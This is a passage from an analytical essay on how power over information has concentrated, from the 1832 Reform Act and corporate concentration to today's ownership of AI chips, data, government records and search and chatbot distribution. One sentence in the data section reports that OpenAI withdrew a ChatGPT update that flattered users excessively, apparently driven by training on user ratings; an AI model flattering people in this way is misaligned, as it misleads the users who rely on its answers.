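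The estimates from this method, and from matching similar constituencies, are two to five times as large as the simple one. The lower end of that range would explain all of the reformers' gain. The upper end would explain two and a half times the gain, which could be right only if something else was turning voters against reform. The direction of the effect is therefore more certain than its size. The evidence for an effect is also stronger because riots near a constituency do not predict how it voted in 1830, before most of the riots took place.

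MPs seem to have had different motives from voters. Aidt and Franck, in *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?*, studied the decisive vote of March 1831, when the House of Commons approved the bill in principle by 302 votes to 301. They compared three explanations: fear of revolution, peaceful public pressure and self-interest. Violent unrest in cities had some influence on MPs, but unrest in the countryside had none. Petitions and public agitation for reform mattered more than urban violence. MPs were also more likely to support the bill if their county would gain seats. Two more votes against would have stopped the bill, and Aidt and Franck estimate that removing the violence, the agitation or the self-interest would have changed at least that many.

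These results are compatible with the effect of the Swing riots on voters. Most MPs did not live in their constituencies, particularly the small rural ones, so a burning barn could frighten a market town's electors but not their MP. Fear helped produce a reforming majority at the election that followed, but it was not the main reason the bill survived long enough for an election to be fought over it.

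Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico proposed a different kind of self-interest in their 2004 article "Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?". In their account, a small electorate encourages politicians to buy votes with favours, and many members of the elite would be better off if politicians provided public goods instead. In a town with ten voters and £1,000 to spend, for example, a sewer might be worth £120 to each resident. A politician who promises the money to six of the voters offers them £167 each and defeats the sewer. No voter knows in advance whether he will be among the six, so each can expect £100 on average. If the town doubles its electorate to twenty, a majority takes eleven votes, and splitting the money among eleven people gives them only £91 each. The sewer now wins, and each of the ten original voters gets a benefit worth £120 instead of an expected £100.

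This theory does not depend on riots, and it fits the growth of spending on water and sanitation in Victorian towns. However, the vote of March 1831 is weak evidence for it, because MPs who expected their county to gain seats were seeking an advantage for themselves or their party, which is a different motive from wanting better sanitation.

Industrial growth alone seems to have contributed little. Aidt and Franck's *How to get the snowball rolling and extend the franchise*, another study of the votes on the bill, found only limited support for modernisation theory, which holds that economic development itself brings democracy.

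The act did not give the vote to the labourers who rioted, so they gained nothing directly. Many urban working men got the vote in 1867, many farm labourers in 1884, and women on the same terms as men only in 1928. Wages had begun to catch up with output in the 1840s, when hardly any workers could vote, so voting rights cannot have started that recovery.

### From small firms to large ones

American tax records show how large companies have grown over a century. Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann (2024), in *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration*, digitised the tax authority's annual reports, which grouped corporations by size, and used the number of firms and total assets in each group to estimate the share held by the largest. The top 1 per cent of corporations held 70 per cent of all corporate assets in the early 1930s and 97 per cent by 2018. The share of the top 0.1 per cent rose from 47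 to 88 per cent. Concentration rose faster in manufacturing and mining before the 1970s and faster in services, retail and wholesale after that.

Many economists date rising concentration from the early 1980s. Brynjolfsson and Unger (2023), in *The Macroeconomics of Artificial Intelligence*, for example, describe a dramatic increase since then in the United States and many other advanced economies. The increase is real, but starting in 1980 makes it easy to mistake a long trend for a break. The top 1 per cent of American corporations had 2.3 times the assets of all the others combined in the early 1930s and 32 times as much in 2018, growth of about 3 per cent a year. The ratio of the five hyperscalers' AI chips to everyone else's recently grew much faster, by about 23 per cent a year, but shares of a new market can change quickly for a couple of years, whereas the American figure is an average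 over every industry and nearly nine decades.

The top 1 per cent consists of tens of thousands of firms, so these figures also do not mean that a few companies own everything. If 5,000 companies of equal size held 88 per cent of assets, they would add less than 2 points to the HHI. Kwon and colleagues decline to draw conclusions about market power. A supermarket chain that opens branches in new towns increases national concentration, yet shoppers in those towns may have more choice. If large firms had steadily gained the ability to overcharge, we would expect profits as a share of sales to have risen over the century, but they show no upward trend.

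James Beniger, an American sociologist, linked the rise of large organisations to information in *The Control Revolution* (1986). He argued that steam power moved goods and people faster than anyone could coordinate them with letters and ledgers. In 1841, two passenger trains collided on the Western Railroad in Massachusetts, killing two people, and the company responded with fixed timetables, written reports and a clear chain of command. The same problem later affected factories and then sales. A mill that Henry Crowell opened in Ohio in 1882 could produce more oatmeal than Americans wanted to eat, so he sold it in small boxes under the Quaker name and advertised it nationally. Firms then turned to market research to learn who was buying. Beniger saw computers as a late step in a process that began in the 1840s.

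Like many explanations that start from a need, his theory overlooks failures, because a firm may badly need better information and go bankrupt without finding it, and a history of the solutions leaves out such firms. The timing does partly support him. The 100 largest American manufacturers held about 20 per cent of manufacturing assets in 1909 and over 50 per cent by the 1970s, which means that much of the increase came before most factories had computers. Forms, telephones and punched cards must have been enough to run very large companies.

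Some evidence also links concentration to investment in information. In an earlier draft of the same study, Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann (2021) reported that concentration rose most in industries that invested heavily in research and information technology, and at around the time they did so. They left this finding out of the published abstract. Even if it is correct, concentration could have led to the investment, because large firms can more easily afford laboratories and computers.

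If Beniger is right, companies have been collecting information about their customers for at least a century because they could not sell their output without it. A firm that observes its users today is continuing that practice, so a claim that it has broken with the past has to rest on how much it learns about each person or what it can do with that knowledge.

### Electricity, computing and the internet

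The benefits of later technologies also took decades to arrive. Kishtainy cites Crafts, who found that steam did little for British productivity before 1830 because the industries that used it were still a small part of the economy. The first American power stations opened in the 1880s, but electric motors supplied most factory power only from about 1920, because factories had been built around a single steam engine that drove every machine through shafts and belts. Owners gained little by replacing that engine with one large electric motor. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building.

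The table adds the point at which the gains spread to most people. The dates are approximate.

| Technology | Early commercial use | Large effect on productivity | Spread of the gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam | 1770s | After 1830 | Wages begin to follow output in the 1840s |
| Electricity | 1880s | 1920s | Top earners' share of income falls in the 1930s and 1940s |
| Computing | 1950s | Late 1990s | Real wages flat in many leading economies since the late twentieth century |

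The lag was about seventy years for steam and about sixty for electricity. Computing has already taken longer than both, but its lag is shorter than either if counted from the first personal computers. Three cases are too few for a rule, and the technology may not have caused the last step. Thomas Piketty and Emmanuel Saez estimated that the best-paid tenth of Americans received about 45 per cent of income in the late 1920s and about a third by the mid-1940s. They attributed the fall mainly to depression, war and progressive taxes. Without those events, electricity might have kept enriching the same people for much longer.

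The best-known account of who gained from computing and the internet is "The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms" (2020), by David Autor and four colleagues. Using American census data, they found that the average share of an industry's sales going to its four largest firms rose between 1982 and 2012, from about 38 to 43 per cent in manufacturing and from about 15 to 30 per cent in retail. Labour's share of income fell most in the industries where concentration rose most.

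They attribute this to sales moving between firms. Suppose a few very productive companies pay 50 per cent of the value they add in wages and all others pay 70 per cent. If the productive companies grow from a fifth of the industry to two-fifths, labour's share falls from 66 to 62 per cent, even though no company has changed the share it pays in wages. The internet may encourage such shifts, because customers can compare prices easily and a good website can serve a whole country. But the finding is a correlation across industries, and weaker competition could produce a similar pattern.

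Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, argues that in personal computing, the internet, mobile phones and now AI, use spreads quickly while production stays concentrated. He argues by analogy and does not test the claim, but the history of electricity supports it. By 1930 roughly two-thirds of American homes had electricity, and in 1932 eight holding companies controlled almost three-quarters of the investor-owned industry. Sixteenth-century printing fits the claim less well, since dozens of towns had several competing printers.

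A technology can be widely used while few people control it. A family with electric light was better off than one with candles, but it had no more influence over the electricity company. The internet gave its users more power than electricity did, because they could publish as well as read. For AI, the equivalent question is whether users can run and change a model themselves or can only send requests to somebody else's.

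### When labour could be withheld

Different kinds of industrial power often moved in opposite directions at the same time. Parliament passed the Reform Act in the middle of Engels' pause, while owners' share of income was still rising. Around 1900, about 60 per cent of British men could vote, yet the richest 1 per cent of the population owned roughly 70 per cent of personal wealth, according to estimates by the economist Facundo Alvaredo and colleagues. In the United States, large corporations increased their share of assets between the 1930s and the 1970s while top earners' share of income fell. The same could happen with information. Compute could become more concentrated while courts and voters gained more control over its owners, or more people could use AI while having less influence over it.

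Where power spread, one important reason was that rulers and employers needed other people's labour and those people could withhold it. In Allen's model, employers needed workers because machines could not easily replace them. Factories also brought workers together in one place, where they could organise. In April 1893 the Belgian parliament rejected universal male suffrage, and a general strike began. Within a week parliament had given every adult man a vote, though men with property or education got extra votes. But a second general strike, in 1902, failed to remove the extra votes.

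Employers' need for labour did not protect black voters in the American South, where workers could not safely withhold that labour. After the Civil War, the region's cotton farms depended on black workers, and black men gained the right to vote. But debts, vagrancy laws and violence made it dangerous for these workers to leave or strike, and from about 1890 southern states took the vote away again. Louisiana had about 130,000 registered black voters in 1896 and about 1,300 in 1904.

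The Swing riots do not fit this explanation well. Many rioters were destroying threshing machines that had taken their winter work. Their labour was becoming less valuable, but they could still disrupt public order, and this frightened voters into supporting reform. This suggests that people who are not economically necessary can sometimes force concessions if rulers find it difficult or expensive to suppress them. Suppressing them has usually required soldiers and police, who can also refuse to cooperate. Whether AI reduces the need for workers, soldiers and police is the subject of "Checking whether those in control still depend on many people".

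### Countries where the vote did not spread

Most people who argue that industrialisation leads to democracy have Britain, the United States or Western Europe in mind. This choice of cases can produce the conclusion by itself. Suppose twenty industrial countries faced serious unrest, and ten extended the vote while ten sent in the army. A historian who studied only today's long-established democracies would look mainly at the ten that extended the vote and conclude that unrest always leads to reform.

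In *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*, Aidt, Leon and colleagues reduce this problem by looking beyond Britain to the rest of nineteenth-century Europe and to Africa, and they find that credible threats of revolution regularly preceded reform. The comparison of English constituencies in 1831 also partly avoids it, because it includes places that did not vote for reform. But all those constituencies had the same government, so the study can show that riots moved voters there, but not whether a different government would have responded to those voters. Even the British government used repression alongside reform, hanging 19 of the Swing rioters and transporting nearly 500 to Australia.

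Other industrial states resisted for much longer. Prussia, the largest state in Germany, became a major industrial power while its voting system divided electors into three classes by the taxes they paid, so a wealthy man's vote could count for many times as much as a worker's. The system survived an attempt at reform in 1912 and lasted until Germany's defeat in 1918. Russia is a harder case for Acemoglu and Robinson, because voting rights there turned out to be almost as easy to take back as any other concession. A general strike in 1905 forced the tsar to grant an elected parliament, but in 1907, when the unrest had passed, he changed the electoral law to favour landowners. The Soviet government that came to power ten years later industrialised the country much further without allowing competitive elections.

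Makrehchi's survey of history has a similar problem. He concludes that no past change was a true singularity, because institutions eventually absorbed each one. One of his examples is the Columbian Exchange, the movement of people, crops and diseases between Europe and the Americas after 1492. Spain's institutions absorbed it and grew richer, but the Aztec and Inca empires fell to Spain within about fifty years of Columbus's first voyage, and disease, war and forced labour killed most of their people.

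## Measuring who controls compute and data today

In the early 1890s, British owners held about two-thirds of the world's submarine telegraph cables. Historians know this because contemporaries published lists of cables, with their lengths and landing points. Nobody publishes such a list of AI chips, and buyers rarely disclose how many they have, so every figure for who controls compute is an estimate. Data is even harder to measure, because different kinds of data have no common unit.

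### Estimating who owns the chips

Epoch AI starts with the number of chips each designer has sold, then works out who bought them. It assigns all the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves to those companies. Nvidia's chips are harder to assign because Nvidia has many customers and names few of them.

Nvidia tells investors roughly how much of its data-centre revenue comes from its largest buyers. For the quarter ending in January 2025, it said "large cloud service providers" accounted for about half. Epoch AI assumes the phrase means Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle, and that "hyperscalers" means those four plus Meta. It then uses analysts' estimates to divide the revenue among them. The research firm Omdia, for example, estimated that in 2024 Microsoft bought 485,000 of Nvidia's AI chips, Meta 224,000, Amazon 196,000, Google 169,000 and Oracle 125,000.

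Epoch AI checks these estimates against what the companies spend on equipment and buildings. By analysts' figures, Meta accounted for about 11 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2024. If that share had stayed the same in 2025, Nvidia's chips would have made up a shrinking part of Meta's capital spending, even though AI was driving that spending up. Epoch AI found this implausible and raised its estimate of Meta's 2025 share to about 13 per cent.

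The last step converts revenue into chips. Large buyers get a discount, so a dollar of theirs buys more chips than the average dollar. If they make up a fraction h of the market and pay a fraction d less than everyone else, they get this many times the average number of chips per dollar:

(1 − hd) / (1 − d)

With half the market and a discount of 5 to 10 per cent, they get 3 to 6 per cent more.

Epoch AI uses electricity data to estimate how many chips CoreWeave has. CoreWeave is the largest of the "neoclouds" (newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips). In 2024 it added 197,000 chips and 290 megawatts of power, or 1,472 watts per chip. In 2025 it disclosed only its power, so Epoch AI estimated the number of chips by assuming 1,472 watts for each one, and more for newer models. At typical rental prices, the estimated chips would have brought in about $4.9 billion in 2025, compared with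 the $5.1 billion CoreWeave reported.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) finds that Google owns the most AI compute, and that almost 4 million of its roughly 5 million H100-equivalents come from its own TPU chips. The figures for the other four hyperscalers come from Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026). The shares in the table assume total sales of 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025.

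| Owner, end of 2025 | H100-equivalents (millions) | Approximate share |
|---|---|---|
| Google | about 5 | 25% |
| Microsoft | just under 3.5 | 17% |
| Amazon | about 2.5 | 12% |
| Meta | about 2.25 | 11% |
| Oracle | just over 1 | 5% |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 | 4% |
| xAI | 0.55 | 3% |
| All Chinese companies, official purchases | just over 1 | 5% |

Epoch AI reports that the five hyperscalers have a combined share of 71 per cent. An HHI calculated from their individual shares would be about 1,300, well below the American threshold of 1,800.

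These estimates measure control rather than legal ownership. For example, Epoch AI attributes the Colossus 2 data centre in Memphis to xAI, although outside investors own part of it. Epoch AI also generally counts chips when their designer records the sale, which can be months before they are running.

The latest figure for the five companies' share is for the end of 2025, because Epoch AI left out the first quarter of 2026, for which the data were not final. That figure could soon be out of date. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Juniewicz and You, 2026) reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, chips sold in 2026 would provide about 60 per cent of the computing power of all chips sold by the end of the year. If the five companies bought half of the new chips, their share would fall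 to about 58 per cent. If they bought 80 per cent, it would rise to about 76 per cent.

Their plans suggest they mean to keep buying. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan reports in *شركات كبرى تتعهد بـ 3 تريليونات دولار للذكاء الاصطناعي* that the same five companies have committed to more than $3 trillion of future spending. Google's commitments alone exceed $1 trillion, about eight times as much as a year earlier. But these totals include electricity, content licences and leases of up to 30 years, so they do not show how many chips each company will own in 2027.

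### Five companies, not three

Before it published the 71 per cent figure, Epoch AI wrote that Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle controlled about two-thirds of the world's compute. Stead and Hobbs attribute over two-thirds to Amazon, Microsoft and Google alone. Those three own about 55 per cent, according to the figures in the table. The confusion may come from cloud spending, of which the same three companies receive somewhat over 60 per cent worldwide.

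The minimum HHI of 1,480 implied by their figure is therefore too high. The three companies' actual shares contribute about 1,080 points, and Meta and Oracle add roughly another 150.

### From lithography machines to finished chips

Concentration increases further up the supply chain. The table gives the largest holder at each stage. The shares measure different things, such as machines, chips and computing capacity.

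| Stage | Largest holder | Approximate share | Governments that can block sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines that print the finest circuits | ASML | 100% | Netherlands; United States, through American parts |
| Manufacture of leading AI chips | TSMC | Nearly all | Taiwan; United States, through American tools and designs |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix | Over half in 2025 | South Korea; United States, through American tools |
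| Chip design | Nvidia | Over 60% of capacity | United States |
| Ownership of chips | Google | 25% of capacity | United States |

ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the smallest features on a chip. TSMC, in Taiwan, uses them to manufacture chips that other companies design. The Taipei Times (2026) cites Stanford University's AI Index for TSMC's near-monopoly, and the figure for Nvidia's share comes from Epoch AI. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron share the market for high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor.

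Refusing to supply a customer gives these holders power only if it hurts the customer more than the supplier. In 2026 it would hurt customers badly. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026) finds that chip production now limits how fast companies can add compute. According to IFP, an American think tank, all leading US AI chips compete for at least one scarce input, such as memory, and some customers have offered twice the normal price to secure supply. A customer that TSMC turned away could hardly find another manufacturer. But TSMC relies on a few large customers for much of its income, so refusing them would hurt it too. TSMC also depends on ASML, whose machines it could not replace.

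Governments have used these chokepoints more openly than companies have. The Netherlands has kept ASML's most advanced machines out of China since 2019, and the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips there since October 2022. Mathur reports in *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* that chip companies sought permission to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, and the US government approved 879,868. Several large approved orders had still not shipped. Taiwan had less success in September 2025, when it announced restrictions on chip exports to South Africa in a diplomatic dispute and suspended them within days.

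Export controls also encourage substitutes. Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the main source of AI computing power in China, at least by the chips' rated speed, because official Nvidia sales there paused. But Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in semiconductor supply.

### Compute by country

A count of chips by country can go by the owner's nationality or the chips' location. The two counts can differ considerably, because American companies build data centres abroad and Chinese companies rent foreign ones.

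| What the figure measures | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Performance of known AI supercomputers, early 2025 | 75% | 15% |
| Destination of compute supplied since 2022 | 72% | about 10% |
| Nationality of owners, end of 2025 | at least 71% | just over 5% |

The first row comes from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz and colleagues, 2025), which uses public information on about 500 large systems. Pilz and colleagues estimate that these represented only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's total. They found that companies' share of the performance rose from 40 per cent in 2019 to 80 per cent in 2025, while the share of governments and universities fell. This is one of the clearest changes in the control of compute, although it partly reflects the growth of a commercial industry that barely existed in 2019.

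The second row uses customs records. Factories in Taiwan package nearly all advanced AI chips, so Epoch AI can track where the chips go from there (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*). China received about 18 per cent of the chips but only about 10 per cent of the computing power, because many of its chips were weaker models.

The third row leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI's median estimate for these is about 660,000 H100-equivalents, or 3 per cent of the world's stock, with a range from 300,000 to 1.6 million. Adding the median to official purchases gives China about 8 per cent, close to the customs figure. Even at the top of the range, Chinese owners would have less computing power than Google and Microsoft combined.

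The American lead in AI compute is growing. Banyan Hill's investor newsletter, *Chart of the Week*, cites Epoch AI figures showing that the United States received 60 to 63 per cent of new AI compute each year from 2022 to 2024, about 72 per cent in 2025 and 78 per cent in the first half of 2026. These are shares of new supply, which can change faster than shares of all existing compute, and the series is too short to test for a break with an earlier trend.

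The United States may narrowly meet criterion 2 (a share above the historical peak), the peak being Britain's two-thirds of the world's cables. Britain's share fell to little more than half by 1908, as other countries laid their own cables.

### Owners, tenants and the power to cut off

Anthropic, like OpenAI, rents nearly all the chips it uses, mainly from Amazon and Google. In 2026 it also agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2 from its rival xAI. Epoch AI puts the price at up to $15 billion a year. Microsoft rents some chips from neoclouds and rents them out to its customers, so it may not own the chips it bills OpenAI for.

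Cloud companies sometimes withdraw services from a customer. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some storage and AI services to Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, after the *Guardian* reported that the unit kept recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. The newspaper also reported that the unit had by then moved the recordings elsewhere. Microsoft could refuse to store the recordings but could not make the unit give them up.

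Cutting off OpenAI or Anthropic would be far more disruptive, because no other cloud provider has a million spare chips. The provider would also lose a lot of money. OpenAI is Oracle's largest cloud customer, and Google and Amazon both own stakes in Anthropic and rent computing capacity to it. OpenAI and Anthropic have both added suppliers, which reduces the damage any one supplier could do.

The AI companies that rent compute are also gaining share. OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 15 to 20 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculates that if they started with 20 per cent and their compute grew fourfold each year while the world's tripled, they would use 40 per cent after two and a half years and about 80 per cent after five. Anthropic's recent spending is consistent with fourfold growth. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing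 by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in the whole of 2023. But the world's chip factories limit how long any company's compute can grow faster than the total.

### Reasons to think compute is less concentrated

A few developers make the most capable AI systems, but the five largest developers probably used under half of the world's compute at the end of 2025. Much of the rest went to recommendation systems, image generators, biological research and other companies' language models. This is good evidence against two or three AI laboratories controlling the world's compute, but weaker evidence against concentrated ownership, because Google and Meta run their recommendation systems largely on chips they own.

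New owners have also appeared. CoreWeave had 17,000 chips at the end of 2022 and about 520,000 three years later. According to Epoch AI, projects backed by governments outside the United States, usually through private companies, accounted for about 15 per cent of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025. Nvidia said that its growth in the quarter ending in January 2026 came mainly from customers other than the hyperscalers. Yet the hyperscalers' share of all compute rose over 2024 and 2025, and they rent some of the newcomers' chips.

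Nvidia may be losing market share to Google's chips. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which supplies TPUs to Google, doubled its shipments between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents. If total sales grew at their usual rate of about 25 per cent a quarter, the TPUs' share of new capacity rose by about 60 per cent. Nvidia's share would then have fallen, unless the TPUs' gain came mostly from smaller designers' share.

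There is less evidence that Nvidia's share of installed capacity has fallen. Estimates of "over 60 per cent" and "about 65 per cent" are too close to establish a trend, and the share also depends on the unit of measurement. A Russian report on Epoch AI's work, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), describes an index of how many AI agents a chip could serve at once, which gives weight to memory and the connections between chips. In mid-2026 Nvidia's Blackwell family had 50 per cent of the world's peak computing power but about 73 per cent of its capacity on this index. The index measures potential, and in a test with one model a leading Blackwell system produced only about half the output the index predicted.

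A smaller share for Nvidia also would not necessarily spread control more widely. Google is already the largest owner of compute because it has so many of its own chips, called TPUs. If it keeps the additional TPUs, competition in chip design will make ownership more concentrated. Ownership may become less concentrated if Google or Broadcom sells them to companies such as Anthropic.

### Who holds which data

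A chip that one company buys is unavailable to everyone else, but many companies can use the same text at once. The power a company gets from data therefore depends on whether others can copy it and whether having more of it gives a lasting lead.

Public text is the easiest kind to copy. Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation, has collected web pages for well over a decade and gives them away. More text does improve a language model, but with diminishing returns. In "Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" (2022), Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind estimated a model's error L in predicting text from its size N and the amount of training text D:

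L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

N is the number of adjustable values in the model, and D is measured in tokens, which are words or parts of words. A developer who trains on 10 trillion tokens instead of 1 trillion reduces the last term from about 0.18 to 0.09, but the 1.69 is constant. A later replication by Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues found somewhat larger returns to data.

But public text has become less freely available. Shayne Longpre and colleagues found in "Consent in Crisis" (2024) that within about a year, websites had restricted over a quarter of the most important sources in one widely used collection. This favours developers who copied the pages earlier. It also favours Google, because few publishers can risk blocking the crawler that puts them in its search results.

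Publishers, film studios and forums can license their archives. Reddit agreed in 2024 to let Google use its posts for a reported $60 million a year, and later made a deal with OpenAI. Sellers have good reason to license the same archive to several buyers, so money is usually the main barrier for a new developer. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. The judge in that case had ruled that training on books the company had lawfully bought was fair use, which leaves other developers a cheaper option. No public study shows that a licensed archive has given any developer a lasting lead.

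The evidence for a lasting lead is strongest for records of user behaviour, such as searches and clicks, which Google, Meta and Amazon hold and outsiders normally cannot copy. In "How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?", Tobias Klein and colleagues compared Google with a small search engine and varied how much data the small one could use. With enough data, the small engine produced results of similar quality, lagging mainly on rarer searches. A dominant search engine sees many more of these rarer searches, so it gives better answers and keeps its users. In 2024 a federal court found that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search, partly by denying rivals data on this scale.

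But older records may add little. Lesley Chiou and Catherine Tucker found that when Yahoo and Bing began keeping search logs for a shorter time, the change had little effect on the accuracy of their results. The two findings are compatible if a search engine depends more on having many recent searches than on having a long history. In that case, a company that lost its users would soon lose most of its advantage.

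Chatbot companies also hold their users' conversations, which can include medical worries, drafts of contracts and accounts of quarrels with a spouse. Rivals cannot copy these conversations, but users can usually export their own, and courts can order companies to disclose them. In the *New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI, a judge ordered the company to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. Many of these companies also train their models on consumers' conversations unless the user opts out.

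It is uncertain whether this improves their models. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that flattered users excessively, and said that new training signals based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed to the flattery.

Conversations with chatbots matter at least as much for observing people. For a 2025 study of how people use ChatGPT, OpenAI used software to classify about 1.1 million conversations without any researcher reading them. Medieval confessors could not have pooled what they heard in this way.

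### When governments join their databases

Governments hold tax returns, benefit claims, health records and immigration files. The law often requires people to supply this information, and no company could lawfully collect all of it. It is less useful for training a better model than for learning about particular people's circumstances, and officials can learn more when they can link one file to another.

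Since the 1970s, American law has discouraged federal agencies from linking their records. A 1965 proposal for a National Data Center, which would have pooled statistical records from several agencies, failed after congressional hearings. The Privacy Act of 1974 forbids agencies to disclose a person's records without consent, with listed exceptions. A 1988 law usually requires a written agreement before agencies match files by computer, which was already an established practice by then. In 1977, for example, the federal welfare department compared its rolls with the government payroll to find employees who might be drawing benefits improperly.

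In March 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to remove "information silos" and give designated officials full access to unclassified records. The order also sought data from state programmes that receive federal money. Several lawsuits followed, with mixed results:

- **Social Security.** A judge in Maryland restricted access by the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Trump's cost-cutting team, but in June 2025 the Supreme Court suspended the restriction while the case continued. In January 2026 government lawyers corrected earlier statements to the court and admitted that DOGE staff had shared data through an outside server that the agency had not approved.
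- **Tax.** The immigration authorities asked the tax agency for the addresses of 1.28 million people and received about 47,000. One federal judge in Washington had refused in May 2025 to block the agreement behind this request. Another found in November that the sharing was probably unlawful and halted it.
- **Medicaid.** In August 2025 a judge in California barred immigration officials from using several states' records from this health programme for people on low incomes. In December he allowed them basic details, such as addresses, but not medical information.

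The government also linked a system for checking immigration status to Social Security records, so that states could check whole voter rolls. Before the link, no state could have done this in a few weeks. Texas checked more than 18 million registered voters and got back 2,724 names of possible non-citizens, some of whom turned out to be citizens.

These links connect particular files, and nobody has publicly shown that a single database contains them all. The change so far is that agencies share records for purposes far from the one they were collected for, and people often learn of it through a lawsuit. Courts have slowed some of the sharing, but officials still know what they saw before a judge halted a transfer.

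Chinese regulations in force since August 2025 require government departments to share data unless it falls into a protected category, and bar them from collecting again what they can get from one another. The Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 limits what companies and state bodies may do with personal data, but it lets state bodies process what their legal duties require. No independent court can halt a transfer that the party leadership wants. Even so, departments and local governments have long kept their data to themselves, which is one reason the central government needed the regulations. Combining records also creates a target for thieves. In 2022 an anonymous seller offered what the seller said were Shanghai police records on a billion people.

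### Paper, cables and rented computers

Control of a scarce input to information has many precedents. From 1935, a Mexican state company had a monopoly on importing newsprint, so the government could punish a hostile newspaper by withholding paper. Governments have decided who may use radio frequencies since the early twentieth century. British cable makers depended on gutta-percha, a tree gum from South-East Asia, to insulate undersea wires, and Britain controlled much of the trade through Singapore.

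International Business Machines (IBM) is a closer precedent for the ownership of compute. In the 1960s it had about 70 per cent of the American market for large computers, and most of its customers rented their machines. IBM therefore owned a much larger share of computing equipment than Google does today. But customers kept the machines in their own buildings and had their own staff run them, so IBM could end a lease but could not see what its customers were working on.

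Paper, like chips today, served scientific research, surveillance, search and conversation, through laboratory notebooks, police files, library catalogues and letters. But paper only stored words, and people had to read and write them. Chips do part of the reading and writing themselves, and an owner can move them from one use to another without building anything. No earlier input combined this flexibility with so few owners. In mid-2025, according to outside estimates, Meta divided its chips about equally between recommending content and developing advanced AI, and later that year it gave priority to advanced AI. xAI built Colossus 1 for its own models and now rents it to a competitor.

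Compute is of little use for surveillance without records of what people do, and the same organization does not always control both. Google has a quarter of the world's compute, a search engine, a chatbot and detailed records of its users' behaviour, which makes it the strongest candidate under criterion 3 (joint control of functions once controlled separately). The US government has tax, health and immigration records that Google lacks but owns little of the compute. The Chinese state can demand both records and computing power from companies under its jurisdiction, but those companies own less than a tenth of the world's AI chip capacity.

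## Measuring who controls distribution and what it does to beliefs

Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute but handles about nine-tenths of the world's searches. StatCounter, which counts the visits that search engines send to a large sample of websites, has put Google's share near 90 per cent for more than a decade. According to the federal court that ruled against Google in 2024, the company's share in the United States rose from 80 per cent in 2009 to almost 90 by 2020. That is a slow rise, and several earlier holders of power over information had as large a share of a national channel. More recently, Google has begun to write many of the answers itself, and hundreds of millions of people have begun to put their questions to chatbots instead.

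### Search engines, feeds and chatbots in 2026

In 2026, for the first time, more people across 48 markets got online news from social media and video networks (54 per cent) than from news organisations' own websites and apps (51 per cent), according to the Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026). Two companies own most of the largest networks. Google owns YouTube, which 69 per cent of respondents use for any purpose and 24 per cent use for news, according to Press Gazette. Meta owns Instagram, WhatsApp and Facebook. Facebook is still the largest network for news, and 67 per cent of respondents use it for any purpose.

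Meta said in late 2025 that about 3.5 billion people, more than two-fifths of humanity, used at least one of its apps every day. No earlier holder seems to have reached so many. The Chinese party-state of the mid-1970s governed about 22 per cent of the world's people, but it ran all the legal media and had loudspeakers in most villages, and those people had hardly any other source of news. Many of Meta's users open its apps for other things, such as family photographs, and in Kennedy and Prat's 2017 survey Facebook had only 6 per cent of Americans' attention to news. On criterion 2, Meta passes the historical peak in how many people one holder can reach, but probably not in how much of their news comes from that holder.

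OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, about 15 per cent of the world's population. For a Reuters Institute study, YouGov asked 18,921 people in nine countries that August and September how they used AI. The table combines figures from ECO's *Só 8% das pessoas usam IA para notícias* (2026) and *AI is becoming an information gateway* by Simon (2026), a co-author of the study.

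| In the past week | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Saw or used AI answers in a search engine | 57% |
| Chose to use a generative AI system | about 50% |
| Used ChatGPT | 34% |
| Used Gemini (Google) | 24% |
| Used Copilot (Microsoft) | 11% |
| Used Claude (Anthropic) | 7% |
| Used AI for news | 8% |

More people saw AI answers in a search engine than chose to open a chatbot, so the owner of a familiar search page can show a new kind of answer to people who never asked for it.

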